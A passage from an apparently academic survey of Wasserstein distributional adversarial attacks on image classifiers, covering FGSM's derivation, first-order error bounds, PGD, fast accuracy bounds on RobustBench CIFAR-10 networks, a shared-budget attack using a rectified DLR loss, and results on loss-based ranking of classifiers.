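| Bartl and colleagues | ‖·‖∗ | ‖·‖ | p | δ |
| Bai and colleagues | ‖·‖, usually ℓ_r | ‖·‖∗, usually ℓ_s | p | δ |

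The letter q is also easy to misread, because Staib and Jegelka use it for the ground norm, while Bartl et al. and Bai et al. use it for the conjugate of the Wasserstein order. Lyu et al. use ε for the perturbation itself, while many other papers use it for the budget. Sinha et al. write the multiplier as γ, and Shafiee et al. write it as λ.

The position of the star also affects the hypotheses. The uniqueness of h depends on whether the norm that measures moves is strictly convex, but Bartl and colleagues require strict convexity of their unstarred norm, which measures gradients, and state that h is then unique. For ℓ_r with r strictly between 1 and ∞, both norms are strictly convex, so the difference does not affect uniqueness.

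The gradient norm ‖g‖₁ + ‖g‖₂ is strictly convex, but in two dimensions the matching unit ball of moves is a square with rounded corners. Its flat sides allow ties like those of the ℓ∞ norm. These ties do not affect the formula for Υ.

### Whether the Wasserstein derivation adds anything

A sceptic could call the Wasserstein derivation of FGSM needlessly indirect. It starts with every distribution in a ball, but for p = ∞ the problem separates into one problem per input, which researchers had already linearised and solved in 2015. Bai and colleagues themselves write that in this case the Wasserstein distance "essentially degenerates to the uniform distance between images".

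They nevertheless regard recovering FGSM as "a further theoretical underpinning" for the method, and emphasise that the same formula gives attacks for other choices of p and r. They also cite the unified framework of Bui and colleagues (2022), which brings several adversarial training methods into the Wasserstein setting.

Wasserstein theory is not needed to find the FGSM step or its first-order gain, since Lyu and colleagues had already derived both. It is not needed to control the error either, because once the problem has split, the direct proof for FGSM uses only the definition of a gradient and the dual norm. Deriving FGSM from Wasserstein theory also does not change how accurate it is on a real network.

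The Wasserstein formulation supports a broader claim of optimality than the 2015 papers, which compare FGSM with other ways of moving each input within its own ball. The equality for p = ∞ also covers randomised attacks, so FGSM is optimal to first order among these too. However, this follows from the equality itself, which researchers had established by 2017.

Changing r adds little to the family, because the ℓ2 and ℓ1 steps were already in all three 2015 papers. A finite p adds a step in which the distance an input moves depends on Υ, and therefore on the gradients of all the other inputs. A problem that treats each input separately can't produce such a step.

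Staib and Jegelka had already found these steps in 2017. They split the linearised problem into two stages. The first finds the largest first-order gain from moving input i a distance t_i, which is t_i‖g_i‖∗, where g_i is the input's gradient. The second chooses the distances that maximise the average of these gains, keeping the p-average of the distances at most δ. This second stage has the same form as the problem that Lyu and colleagues solved, with inputs in place of pixels, so the best t_i is proportional to ‖g_i‖∗^(1/(p−1)). Since 1/(p − 1) = q − 1, this is the distance in the worst-case map that Bai and colleagues use.

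Staib and Jegelka used the formula to train networks, which they then tested with pointwise attacks. Sinha and colleagues also measured classification errors under pointwise attacks in their main comparison of training methods. To check their robustness guarantees, however, they ran penalised attacks on test data and measured the resulting loss and the budget used. When those attacks reach the exact optimum, they are worst cases for a 2-Wasserstein ball of that size. Bai and colleagues believe that nobody before them had carried out attacks under a distributional threat model, which is therefore too strong. They fixed the radius in advance, allowed other orders and norms, and measured accuracy under the resulting distributional attacks.

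The difference between finite-order and pointwise attacks depends on the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) compares the two kinds of budget in a model with Gaussian data and ℓ2 perturbations. The multiplier varies from input to input when every perturbation has a fixed length. A single multiplier applies to all inputs, as γ does in the penalty problem, when the average squared length is limited instead and the perturbations depend linearly on the data. In high dimensions, the lengths of these perturbations concentrate around a single value, so the two problems become the same.

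## How accurate the first-order approximation is

An error of o(δ) has no definite size at any particular budget. To give it one, suppose that within δ of an input x the gradient changes by at most M, in the ℓ1 norm, per unit of ℓ∞ movement:

‖∇J(x + v, y) − ∇J(x, y)‖₁ ≤ M‖v‖∞.

Let g be the gradient at x. The change in the loss from x to x + v is the integral of ∇J(x + tv, y)·v over t from 0 to 1, so it differs from g·v by at most

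∫₀¹ Mt‖v‖∞² dt = ½M‖v‖∞² ≤ ½Mδ².

No step within the budget can therefore raise the loss by more than δ‖g‖₁ + ½Mδ², and the sign step raises it by at least δ‖g‖₁ − ½Mδ². So one sign step falls short of the best attack by at most Mδ². For p = ∞, averaging these bounds over the data puts V(δ) within ½Mδ² of V(0) + δΥ.

The constant in the bound Mδ² can't be improved. Let J(u) = au − ½Mu|u|, with the data point at 0 and a small a > 0. The gradient at 0 is positive, so FGSM moves the input to δ. But the loss is highest at −δ, and FGSM falls short of that maximum by Mδ² − 2aδ, which approaches Mδ² as a approaches 0.

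For p = 2, *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* bounds the error of the expansion by Mδ², where M is now the rate of change measured in the ground norm and its dual. The integral above gives a bound of Mδ²/2, since the mean of ‖v‖² is at most δ².

### Overshooting

A sign step can lower the loss it is meant to raise. Let J(u) = u − 20u², with the data at 0 and δ = 0.1. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the first-order expansion predicts a gain of 0.1, but the full step to u = 0.1 changes the loss from 0 to 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. The best step is to u = 0.025, where the loss is 0.0125. The sign step therefore falls short of the best loss by 0.1125, which is within the bound of 0.4 for M = 40.

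With a budget of at most 0.025, the sign step would have been the best step. Between 0.025 and 0.05 it goes too far but still raises the loss, and beyond 0.05 it lowers the loss. In general, the sign step is certain to raise the loss if δ is below 2‖g‖₁/M, which is 0.05 in this example. The safe step size therefore depends on the curvature relative to the gradient, and may be tiny where the gradient is tiny. Training on single-step attacks can make the curvature large relative to the gradient, leaving a network that resists FGSM but not an attack with smaller steps.

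### Kinks near the data

A ReLU network has no finite M, because its gradient jumps at every kink. An and Gao (2021), in *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization*, bound the error for losses made of smooth pieces. Let D(x) be the distance from x to the nearest kink, L the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and h the fastest rate at which the gradient changes within one piece. For p = ∞ the error is at most

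hδ² + 2L E_P[max(δ − D(x), 0)].

Inputs further than δ from any kink contribute nothing to the second term. For example, J(x) = x + max(x, 0) has slope 1 below zero and 2 above. If all the data are at −0.001 and δ = 0.01, the expansion gives a gain of 0.01, but the true gain is 0.019. The error is 0.009, which is within the bound of 2 × 2 × 0.009 = 0.036.

The bound may be too loose to be informative for a real network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found many linear pieces between an image and its FGSM counterpart. If most images lie much closer than δ to a kink, the second term is nearly 2Lδ, which is at least about twice the first-order gain δΥ, because Υ can't exceed L. Experiments are then needed to determine whether the expansion works at the budgets people use.

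### Repeated small steps

Projected gradient descent avoids much of the overshooting by recomputing the gradient after each small step. (The name comes from minimisation. The attack climbs the loss.) With a step size α below δ, it repeats

x ← clip(x + α sgn(∇J(x, y))),

where clip returns any pixel that has moved more than δ from its original value to the nearest permitted value.

In the overshoot example with α = 0.01, the attack moves from 0 to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The gradient is negative at 0.03, so the attack steps back to 0.02 and then alternates between the two points. The loss is 0.012 at both, close to the maximum of 0.0125.

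The remainder bound explains the improvement. As long as clipping has no effect, each step of size α increases J by at least α‖∇J‖₁ − ½Mα², with the gradient taken at the current point. Over δ/α steps, the curvature terms add up to ½Mαδ, compared with ½Mδ² for a single step of size δ, so taking ten steps reduces them to a tenth.

Weigand, Roith and Burger (2024), in *Adversarial flows*, worked out what happens as the steps become ever smaller. The limit is a path u(t) along which no pixel moves faster than one unit per unit of time and the loss rises at the rate

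dJ(u(t), y)/dt = ‖∇J(u(t), y)‖₁.

No path with that speed limit can climb faster, by the definition of the dual norm. FGSM is a single Euler step along such a path, since it keeps the starting velocity for the whole time δ. In the overshoot example, the path climbs at full speed to 0.025 and stops there.

The theorem has two versions. If the attack runs only for time δ, no pixel can leave its permitted range, so clipping is never needed and the result holds for any ℓ_r norm. If the attack runs for longer, as attacks usually do, the proof must account for clipping and covers only the ℓ∞ norm. Taking a sign step and then clipping gives a best step for the linearised loss within both the step size and the budget, because these limits apply to each pixel separately. In an ℓ2 attack, stepping along the gradient and then projecting back into the ball can miss the best step that satisfies both limits.

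The extra time can lead to a higher loss. For the earlier loss J(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 30x₁x₂ with δ = 0.1, both pixels increase together until x₁ passes 1/30, when x₂ starts to decrease. At time 0.1 the path has reached about (0.1, −0.033), where the loss is 0.267. It doesn't reach the worst input, (0.1, −0.1), where the loss is 0.4, until time 1/6.

Both versions assume that the gradient is Lipschitz, which excludes ReLU networks. They also establish convergence only along some sequence of shrinking step sizes. Weigand and colleagues do not settle whether every such sequence converges, and point out that the same input can have several steepest paths when steps are equally good.

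The result also holds for whole datasets. If a path of distributions moves at unit speed in the ∞-Wasserstein distance and increases the loss as fast as possible, almost every input follows its own steepest path. Finding an attack's path, like finding the worst case itself, therefore separates into one problem per input.

Increasing the loss as fast as possible at every moment does not guarantee reaching its maximum. In the two-pixel example, an attack that starts at (−0.05, 0.08) ends at (−0.1, 0.1), where the loss is only 0.2. Evaluators therefore often run the attack from several random starting points.

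### The estimate on CIFAR-10 networks

Bai and colleagues compared V(0) + δΥ with a computed value of V(δ) for a WideResNet-28-10, an image classifier that Gowal and colleagues had trained in 2020 to resist attacks. They used cross-entropy, p = r = ∞, and budgets from 1/255 to 10/255, where 1/255 is one level of brightness in an 8-bit image. The computed loss curves upwards, so the linear approximation falls further below it as δ grows. The true gap may be wider, because nobody can compute V(δ) exactly for such a network and attacks can only underestimate it.

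The network's accuracy also falls faster than a straight line would predict.

| Budget δ | Accuracy under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.48% | 0 |
| 2/255 | 84.78% | 4.70 |
| 4/255 | 78.77% | 10.71 |
| 8/255 | 62.80% | 26.68 |

If the loss grew in proportion from its value at 2/255, it would be 18.8 points at 8/255 instead of 26.7. Part of the difference may come from the attacks, because the last row uses AutoAttack and the two rows above it use 50-step projected gradient descent.

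For p = r = 2 and a loss that ignores images the network already misclassifies, V(δ) was instead concave, so the first-order estimate was too high.

### Bounds on adversarial accuracy

People who evaluate classifiers usually care about accuracy more than loss. Let A be the accuracy on unaltered data and A_δ the adversarial accuracy. Bai and colleagues use the expansion to bound the ratio A_δ/A from above and below without running a long attack.

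The upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack is the accuracy that remains after applying the one-step worst-case map, which is FGSM when p = r = ∞. This is an upper bound because the strongest attack must reduce accuracy at least as much as the one-step map does.

The lower bound comes from a counting argument. Let J_c be the average loss on correctly classified images and J_w the average loss on misclassified ones, both before the attack. Then

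V(0) = A J_c + (1 − A) J_w.

Suppose that under the attack that minimises accuracy, neither group's average falls below its original value. V(δ) is then at least A_δ J_c + (1 − A_δ) J_w, and rearranging gives

A_δ/A ≥ (J_w − V(δ))/(J_w − V(0)).

For example, suppose A = 0.9, J_c = 0.3 and J_w = 2.3, so that V(0) = 0.5. In this calculation, an image's loss rises by 2 when it becomes misclassified. If the attacker can raise the average loss only to 0.8, at most another 15% of the images can become misclassified, and the accuracy stays at or above 75%. Since V(δ) is unknown, Bai and colleagues compute the bound twice, once with V(0) + δΥ in its place and once with the average loss after the one-step attack, and keep the smaller result.

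The paper assumes first that the classifier gets some images right and some wrong under every attack in the ball. It also assumes that no attack in the ball changes the distribution of the correctly classified images, or that of the misclassified ones, by more than o(δ) in Wasserstein distance. This second assumption is far stronger than the paper's informal explanation of it, which is that a small attack rarely succeeds. On a finite dataset, an attack that moves every correctly classified image by δ violates the assumption even if no prediction changes, because the distribution of those images has moved by δ.

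For a finite dataset, the asymptotic theorem doesn't need this assumption. Every correctly classified image lies at least some distance D from the nearest error. When p = ∞, an attack with δ below D causes no errors at all. When p is finite but greater than 1, it can cause errors on a share of at most (δ/D)^p, which is negligible compared with δ. The true ratio is therefore 1 − o(δ), while the lower bound is

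1 − δΥ/(J_w − V(0)).

As the budget approaches zero, the bound holds for practically any classifier whose misclassified images have an above-average loss, but the theorem does not guarantee it at a particular budget such as 2/255.

At a fixed budget the bound can fail badly, even with the exact V(δ). Suppose a two-class model gets nine images right, each with a loss of 0.6, and one wrong, with a loss of 3. The average loss is 0.84. If the worst attack raises every loss by 0.2, the nine images have a loss of 0.8, above log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the model gets them all wrong. The lower bound is (3 − 1.04)/(3 − 0.84), or about 0.91, but the true ratio is 0. The counting argument fails because newly misclassified images can have a much lower loss than J_w. On real networks, the attack also raises the loss on many images without changing their predicted class. This makes the bound more likely to hold,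 because the extra loss is treated as if it came from new errors, which lowers the bound.

Bai and colleagues report that, at small budgets, the bounds bracketed the measured ratio across architectures. They tested the networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to resist attacks, which then had 60 CIFAR-10 networks for the ℓ∞ norm and 20 for the ℓ2 norm. They plotted the bounds for pointwise attacks at 2/255 and 4/255 under ℓ∞, and at 1/8 and 1/4 under ℓ2. They report similar results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The measured ratio is only an upper bound on the true one, because the attack used to measure it may have missed some errors. For p = 2, the gap between the bounds varied widely from network to network.

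The bounds are also very fast to compute. These are the times in seconds for 100 images at δ = 8/255, averaged over the networks of each architecture:

| Architecture | AutoAttack | Both bounds |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 197 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-18 | 175 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 271 | 0.17 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 401 | 0.55 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 456 | 0.53 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2,369 | 1.46 |

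The speed-up ranges from about 360 to about 1,600. Against projected gradient descent with 50 steps, it is about 50.

For several networks, the lower bound on A_δ/A fails at a budget of 8/255, because it exceeds the ratio that AutoAttack reached. Bai and colleagues explain that for most of the networks 8/255 lies outside the range where the loss is nearly linear, so the estimate of V(δ) is too low and the bound too high. RobustBench ranks its ℓ∞ networks for CIFAR-10 at this budget, so the bounds are least reliable where a fast substitute for AutoAttack would be most useful.

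As a rule of thumb, Bai and colleagues suggest recomputing the bound with the loss that a five-step attack reaches. If the two values agree, the linear approximation is probably good. If they differ, they suggest using the five-step value and perhaps comparing it with a ten-step version. More steps lower the bound when V(δ) is convex and raise it when V(δ) is concave. The five-step version noticeably tightened the bounds for p = 2.

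The two values can agree even when the first-order approximation is inaccurate. For the earlier loss max(x, 0) with the data at −0.001, neither one step nor five steps move the input, although an attacker with δ = 0.01 could raise the loss by 0.009. Bai and colleagues describe their bounds as "asymptotically certified", but the bounds are not guaranteed to hold at a stated budget, as a certificate usually is.

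### From the sample to unseen data

These quantities all describe a particular dataset. To extend the results to unseen images, Bai and colleagues use the same triangle-inequality argument as Staib and Jegelka. If the training distribution P̂ lies within ε of the distribution P that generated it, the worst-case loss on P is at most V̂(δ) + Lε, where V̂(δ) is the worst-case loss computed from the training set. A similar argument bounds the drop in adversarial accuracy.

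The difficulty, as before, is the size of ε. For 1 < p < n/2, Bai and colleagues bound its expected value by

E[W_p(P̂, P)] ≤ K N^(−1/n),

where K depends on p and n. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and n = 3,072, N^(−1/n) is 0.9965. Fifty thousand images thus improve on the bound for a single image by about a third of one percent. Halving it would take 2^3072 images, a number with 925 digits. Under the ℓ∞ norm no two valid images are more than 1 apart anyway, so a bound close to K is informative only if K is well below 1. Natural images fill very little of the space of possible pixel values, and the true distance may shrink faster than this, but the bound makes no use of that.

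The rule against changing labels also makes W_p(P̂, P) infinite unless the class proportions in P̂ and P match exactly. With two equally common classes and 50,000 independent draws, the chance of an exactly even split is about 0.4%. The expected distance is therefore infinite, and the bound can't hold as stated. One repair is to fix the number of images per class in advance, as CIFAR-10 does, and apply the bound to each class separately.

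The condition p < n/2 also excludes p = ∞, which is FGSM's case. Suppose half of all images of the digit three are black on white and half are white on black. Unless the sample splits exactly in half, some probability has to move from one group to the other. W_∞ is then at least the gap between the groups, however many images the sample contains.

None of this prevents anyone from measuring a trained network's robustness to pointwise attacks. With the network fixed and p = ∞, adversarial accuracy is the share of images that withstand every attack within δ, which is an ordinary average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, puts the result on 10,000 fresh test images within 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence. The number of pixels plays no part. (With a real attack in place of the worst one, the statement applies to accuracy under that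 attack.)

Guarantees for training are harder to obtain because the parameters depend on the training data, so a bound must hold for all parameter values at once. In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gao avoids the rate N^(−1/n) by no longer requiring the ball to contain the true distribution. The worst-case loss over the ball only has to exceed the true loss, and a radius of order 1/√N can suffice for that.

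Gao's argument converts sampling error into a Wasserstein perturbation. It assumes that for some constant τ and every distribution Q,

W_p(Q, P) ≤ √(τ KL(Q‖P)).

Suppose the average loss on a sample is much lower than the true average. The sample then looks as if it came from some other distribution Q with a lower expected loss. The chance of this is roughly exp(−N KL(Q‖P)), which by the assumption is at most exp(−N W_p(Q, P)²/τ). A sample that looks as if it came from a distribution further than √(τt/N) from P therefore has a probability of at most about e^(−t). For p = 1 and a fixed loss, the result is that with probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

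E_P[J] ≤ E_P̂[J] + L√(τt/N).

For inputs in a bounded set, τ can be twice the square of the set's diameter. Valid images have diameter 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so τ = 2. With N = 50,000 and t = 3, which gives 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.011, or 2.8/255, whatever the number of pixels. (Labels again need separate treatment, for instance class by class.)

For p = 2, the bound replaces L with the root mean square of the gradient norm, which is never larger than L, and adds a term of order 1/N. It also requires a stronger assumption about the data. If P has two equal groups separated by a gap D, moving a small share s of the probability across the gap gives a W_2 distance of D√s but a KL divergence of about 2s². No τ satisfies the inequality for every s, so the p = 2 version excludes data that fall into separate clusters.

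In Gao's simplest extension of the bound from one loss to every parameter value, t gains a term of about d log(1 + 2BN), where d is the number of parameters and B is the diameter of the set of permitted parameter values. For ten million parameters, with B = 1, τ = 2 and N = 50,000, the radius is about 68, whereas a radius of 1 already lets the attacker replace any image with any other. A finer argument uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a family of functions can fit random signs. For linear models with bounded weights, this argument gives a radius of order 1/√N without the factor d. Gao also applies it to neural networks trained with a gradient penalty.

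An and Gao extended these results to losses with kinks and to data that are not independent, such as the successive states of a Markov chain. They also bound the sampling error at a fixed budget, and this result includes p = ∞. Suppose that the loss never exceeds C in size. Let R be the Rademacher complexity of the family of losses and R′ that of the corresponding gradient norms. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t), for all parameter values at once and small enough δ,

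|V̂(δ) − V(δ)| ≤ 2R + C√(t/2N) + δ(2R′ + L√(t/2N)) + remainder.

The proof applies the first-order expansion to both the training set and the true distribution. The two expansions differ in the average loss and the average gradient norm. Both are ordinary averages over the sample, so the number of pixels affects the result only through the complexities R and R′ and the constants.

The remainder consists of terms of order δ² and a term for inputs near kinks, much as in the bound on the expansion. If the complexities fall as N grows, more data shrinks the other terms, but it doesn't remove the remainder. At 8/255, where the linear estimate is already inaccurate for most of the networks Bai and colleagues tested, a larger training set would not make this bound tight.

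## Attacks that share one budget across a dataset

Under the distributional threat model with p = 2, an attacker who uses less of the budget on one image can use more on another. Bai and colleagues turned the first-order map into a practical attack of this kind and ran it on the networks from RobustBench. The attack worked well only after they changed the loss, because causing errors requires dividing the budget differently than raising the average loss does.

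### The scaled sign step

For p = 2 and the ℓ∞ norm, each step of the attack is

x ← x + α sgn(∇J) ‖∇J‖₁/Υ,

where α is the step size and Υ is the root mean square of ‖∇J‖₁ over the test set. A projection then brings the altered dataset back into the Wasserstein ball. As in the first-order map, images with larger gradients move further.

Because Υ depends on the whole test set, the attacker must compute every image's gradient before perturbing any image. Projected gradient descent can finish one batch of images before starting the next.

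When the Wasserstein distance d between the original and altered datasets exceeds δ, the projection multiplies every image's displacement by δ/d. Finding d exactly means solving an optimal transport problem over the whole test set. Bai and colleagues considered this too computationally demanding and paired each image with its own altered version. That pairing is one of the possible couplings, so the distance it gives is never less than d, and the altered dataset is certain to lie in the ball. The pairing is also optimal as long as no displacement exceeds half the smallest distance between two images of the same class, because each altered image is then at least as close to its own original as to any other in its class.

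In the toy dataset, the three has slope 7 and the seven has slope 1, so Υ is 5. With α = 0.05, each step moves the three by 0.07 and the seven by 0.01. After two steps the displacements are 0.14 and 0.02. Their root mean square is 0.1, which uses up a budget of δ = 0.1. A third step takes them to 0.21 and 0.03, with a root mean square of 0.15, so the projection multiplies both by 2/3, which returns them to 0.14 and 0.02.

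At p = ∞, the same rescaling would shrink every pixel's change as soon as one pixel's change exceeded δ. Projected gradient descent instead clips only the changes that exceed δ, so the general attack reduces to it only if clipping replaces the rescaling.

### Budget lost on misclassified images

The best p = 2 attack must lower accuracy at least as much as the best pointwise attack with the same δ. But at 8/255, the attack of Bai and colleagues with cross-entropy lowered the RobustBench networks' average accuracy only to 61.32%, while AutoAttack, a pointwise attack, lowered it to 57.66%.

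Logistic regression shows what goes wrong. The input gradient is −y s w, where s is the probability of the wrong label, so images that the model already gets wrong have the largest gradients. Suppose that ‖w‖∗ = 1, and that s is 0.9 on the 10% of images that the model misclassifies and 0.1 on the rest. Then

Υ = √(0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.3.

In a single step with budget δ, the already misclassified images move by 3δ and the others by δ/3. The misclassified images are a tenth of the dataset but use 90% of the budget, measured in squared distance, and moving them produces no new errors. The correctly classified images, which the attacker still needs to flip, move only a third as far as under FGSM.

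This does no harm in a pointwise attack, because each image has its own budget. Cross-entropy therefore works well for p = ∞ but badly for p = 2, where all images share one budget.

Another common choice is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein introduced for AutoAttack in 2020. Let z_y be the score of the true class, and let z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ be the largest and third-largest scores. The loss is

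−(z_y − largest other score)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so the loss, unlike cross-entropy, does not flatten out on images the network classifies with great confidence. It lies between −1 and 0 on correctly classified images, but is positive and has no upper limit on misclassified ones. If the three largest scores are 2.0, 1.95 and 1.9 and the true class has a score of −1, the loss is 3/0.1 = 30. The small denominator also makes the gradient large, so a few such images can take up most of a shared budget. This probably explains why DLR did even worse than cross-entropy, with an average accuracy of 79.00%.

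Bai and colleagues solved the problem by setting the loss to zero on misclassified images. Their rectified loss, ReDLR, equals DLR when DLR is negative and 0 otherwise. Images that the network already gets wrong have zero gradient, so the attack does not move them. An image that crosses the decision boundary during the attack stops there, and later steps move only the images that are still classified correctly.

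| Ground norm and budget | AutoAttack, p = ∞ | Cross-entropy, p = 2 | DLR, p = 2 | ReDLR, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| ℓ2, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

With ReDLR, average accuracy fell 12 points below AutoAttack's result under ℓ∞ and 14 points below it under ℓ2. The higher accuracies for the other losses reflect weak attacks, so they aren't evidence that the networks are robust. Each p = 2 attack ran for 50 steps.

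The drop varied a great deal. Two WideResNet-70-16 networks from 2021, one by Rebuffi and colleagues and one by Gowal and colleagues, had almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 (66.58% and 66.11%), but 47.97% and 59.34% under the p = 2 attack. The WideResNet-28-10 in the earlier table lost 6.7 points more under the p = 2 attack than under the pointwise attack at 2/255, and 14.3 points more at 8/255. All these p = 2 accuracies are upper bounds, so a small drop may mean either that the network is robust or that the attack worked poorly on it. Bai and colleagues did not test training against the attack. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) studied such training.

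### Choosing which images to flip

The attacker wants to raise the share of misclassified images, and even ReDLR is a substitute for that quantity. Classification error is a loss that equals 1 for a misclassified image and 0 otherwise, so its gradient is zero everywhere except on the decision boundary, where it does not exist. Υ is therefore zero, and the first-order map gives no direction because it divides by Υ.

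The problem becomes simple once the attacker knows how far each input is from the nearest error. Let d_i be this distance for input i. Flipping an amount v_i of that input's probability costs v_i d_i^p, and the total budget is δ^p. The worst-case error is then the solution of

maximise Σ v_i subject to 0 ≤ v_i ≤ 1/N and Σ d_i^p v_i ≤ δ^p.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, derived this for a general transport cost and identified it as a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable mixture of divisible goods. Every unit of probability has the same value here, so the best strategy is to flip the inputs nearest to an error first and continue until the budget runs out. Inputs that the classifier already gets wrong have d_i = 0 and use none of the budget.

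The table covers four correctly classified inputs at distances 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from the decision boundary, with δ = 0.1. It gives the fraction of each input's probability that the attacker turns into errors, where an input on the boundary counts as an error.

| Distance | p = ∞ | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | all | all | all |
| 0.1 | all | all | all |
| 0.2 | none | 69% | all |
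| 0.3 | none | none | 17% |
| Error rate | 50% | 67% | 79% |

For p = 2 the budget is δ² = 0.01. Each input carries probability ¼, so moving the two nearest uses ¼ × 0.0025 + ¼ × 0.01 = 0.003125. The remaining 0.006875 is enough to move a probability of 0.006875/0.04, or about 0.172, from the third input, which brings the error rate to 0.5 + 0.172, or about 67%. An attacker who could not split the third input would reach only 50%, the same as the pointwise attacker. The best solution never needs to split more than one input, so on a test set of 10,000 images splitting changes the error rate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

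A gradient attack can fail to find this solution even with a good loss. Suppose the gradient norm is the same at all four inputs. One step of the p = 2 attack then moves every input by 0.1, just as FGSM does, and causes two to be misclassified. With many small steps and a loss that is zero on misclassified inputs, the two nearest inputs stop after moving 0.05 and 0.1. The other two keep moving until the budget runs out, when each has moved about 0.117. Neither reaches the boundary, so the error rate is still 50%, and over two-thirds of the squared budget has been used on inputs that remain correctly classified.

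In the knapsack solution, the attacker makes larger perturbations to images farther from the boundary, as Bai and colleagues expected of a good attacker, but only up to a cutoff distance. It should leave images beyond the cutoff unchanged. The gradient norm at an image does not indicate which side of the cutoff the image is on.

The dual problem provides a check on the solution. For any price t ≥ 0, the worst-case error is at most

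tδ^p + (1/N) Σ max(0, 1 − t d_i^p),

and the best price gives equality. In the example with p = 2, the best price is t = 1/0.2² = 25. The first term is 0.25 and the second is (0.9375 + 0.75)/4, or about 0.422, which again add up to 67%. Each term of the sum falls as d_i grows. Someone who can prove only a lower bound on each distance can therefore still use the formula to obtain a guaranteed upper bound on the error rate. An attack works from the other side. The errors it finds give upper bounds on the distances, and hence a lower bound on the worst-case error.

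When the budget is small enough, the attacker uses all of it on the nearest correctly classified input. Ho-Nguyen and Wright concluded that, among the classifiers that make the fewest errors on the original data, the one that keeps the remaining inputs furthest from the boundary then has the lowest worst-case error. Against a pointwise attacker, a large margin is no better than one just above δ, because neither allows any new errors.

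For larger budgets, the worst-case error stays at or below a fraction ρ exactly when an attack would need at least the whole budget to flip the fraction ρ of the data nearest to misclassification. The average transport cost for that fraction is the conditional value at risk, used earlier to measure the worst losses.

The knapsack also shows how the error rate grows when the distances to the boundary have a density, which we take to be 1 near zero. A pointwise attacker flips a share δ of the data. For p = 2, flipping every point within a distance u of the boundary uses u³/3 of the total budget δ², so the attacker can reach u = (3δ²)^(1/3). At δ = 0.01, the pointwise attacker flips 1% of the data and the p = 2 attacker flips 6.7%. The p = 2 error rate grows like δ^(2/3), which exceeds any fixed multiple of δ when δ is small enough, so an expansion with a finite slope cannot describe it.

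For a linear classifier, a correctly classified input is at distance y(w·x + b)/‖w‖∗ from an error, and the attacker can solve its problem by sorting these distances. For a neural network, computing the distance exactly can be very difficult.

### When the loss ranks classifiers wrongly

The mismatch between loss and error also affects comparisons between trained classifiers. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, proved that for almost all loss functions, a lower worst-case loss does not guarantee a lower worst-case error.

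Their theorem covers every order p from 1 to ∞ and every ground norm ℓ_r. It asks for a loss that orders any two classifiers in the same way as classification error does, on every finite dataset and for every budget. The only losses that meet this demand have the form

b_y + a × (1 for an error, 0 otherwise), with a > 0,

where b_y may depend on the true label but not on the scores. Such losses work because the attacker cannot change labels. The average of b_y is therefore the same for every distribution in the ball and for every classifier, and only the error rate is left to compare.

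The proof that no other loss works starts with the case where there is no attacker. Suppose that a loss takes different values on different correct answers, as cross-entropy does. Classifier A is right on 99 images, with a loss of 0.01 each, and wrong on one, with a loss of 1. Classifier B is right on all 100, with a loss of 0.1 each. A has the lower average loss, about 0.02 against 0.1, but makes more errors, so a loss that works must be constant on correct answers. Similar examples show that it must also be constant on errors, and that the gap between errors and correct answers must be the same for every label. Le and colleagues extend the argument to a positive budget by placing the data points far apart and keeping the scores constant around each one, so that the attacker can change almost nothing.

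A further theorem shows that ranking classifiers by worst-case loss can be badly wrong. For cross-entropy, DLR and many other losses, and for any positive budget, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that the first has the lower worst-case loss, even though an attacker can make it misclassify nearly all the data and cannot make the second misclassify any.

For cross-entropy with two classes and p = 2, the construction needs only one data point. Classifier A is right and almost certain everywhere except at one other point, where the two classes tie. The tie counts as an error and has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. That point is at a distance where the attacker's budget allows at most 99% of the probability to be moved there. The worst-case error is then 99%, and the worst-case loss is about 0.99 × 0.693 = 0.686. Classifier B gives the true class a probability of just over one half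 everywhere, so it never makes an error, but its loss is always 0.69, which is higher than A's worst-case loss.

The theorem applies whenever the lowest loss on errors is above the lowest loss on correct answers but no higher than the least upper bound of the loss on correct answers. With three or more classes, ReDLR also satisfies this condition, because its values on correct answers start at −1 and come arbitrarily close to 0, and its value on every error is 0. Rectifying the loss stops the attacker from wasting budget on misclassified images, but does not make the loss a reliable way to rank networks.

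These results show what can happen for some pair of classifiers, and the proofs use classifiers unlike any trained network, with an error at a single isolated point. Le and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained CIFAR-10 networks by comparing a ResNet-18 with eight others. They point to one that had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy under attack than the ResNet-18, for every order p they tested. They used the best attacks over a fixed set of altered images because nobody can compute the exact worst cases. One clear reversal in eight pairs suggests that the problem occurs in trained networks, but it does not establish how common it is.

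With more than two classes, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy can also miss a possible error on a single image. Suppose there are ten classes and two inputs within the budget. At the first input, the network gives the true class a probability of 0.2 and each other class about 0.089, so it classifies the input correctly with a loss of 1.61. At the second, it gives the true class 0.45 and another class 0.5, so it misclassifies the input with a loss of 0.80. The attacker chooses the first input because its loss is higher, and causes no error. Robey and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can happen even when the attacker finds the exact maximum.

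### Searching first and dividing the budget afterwards

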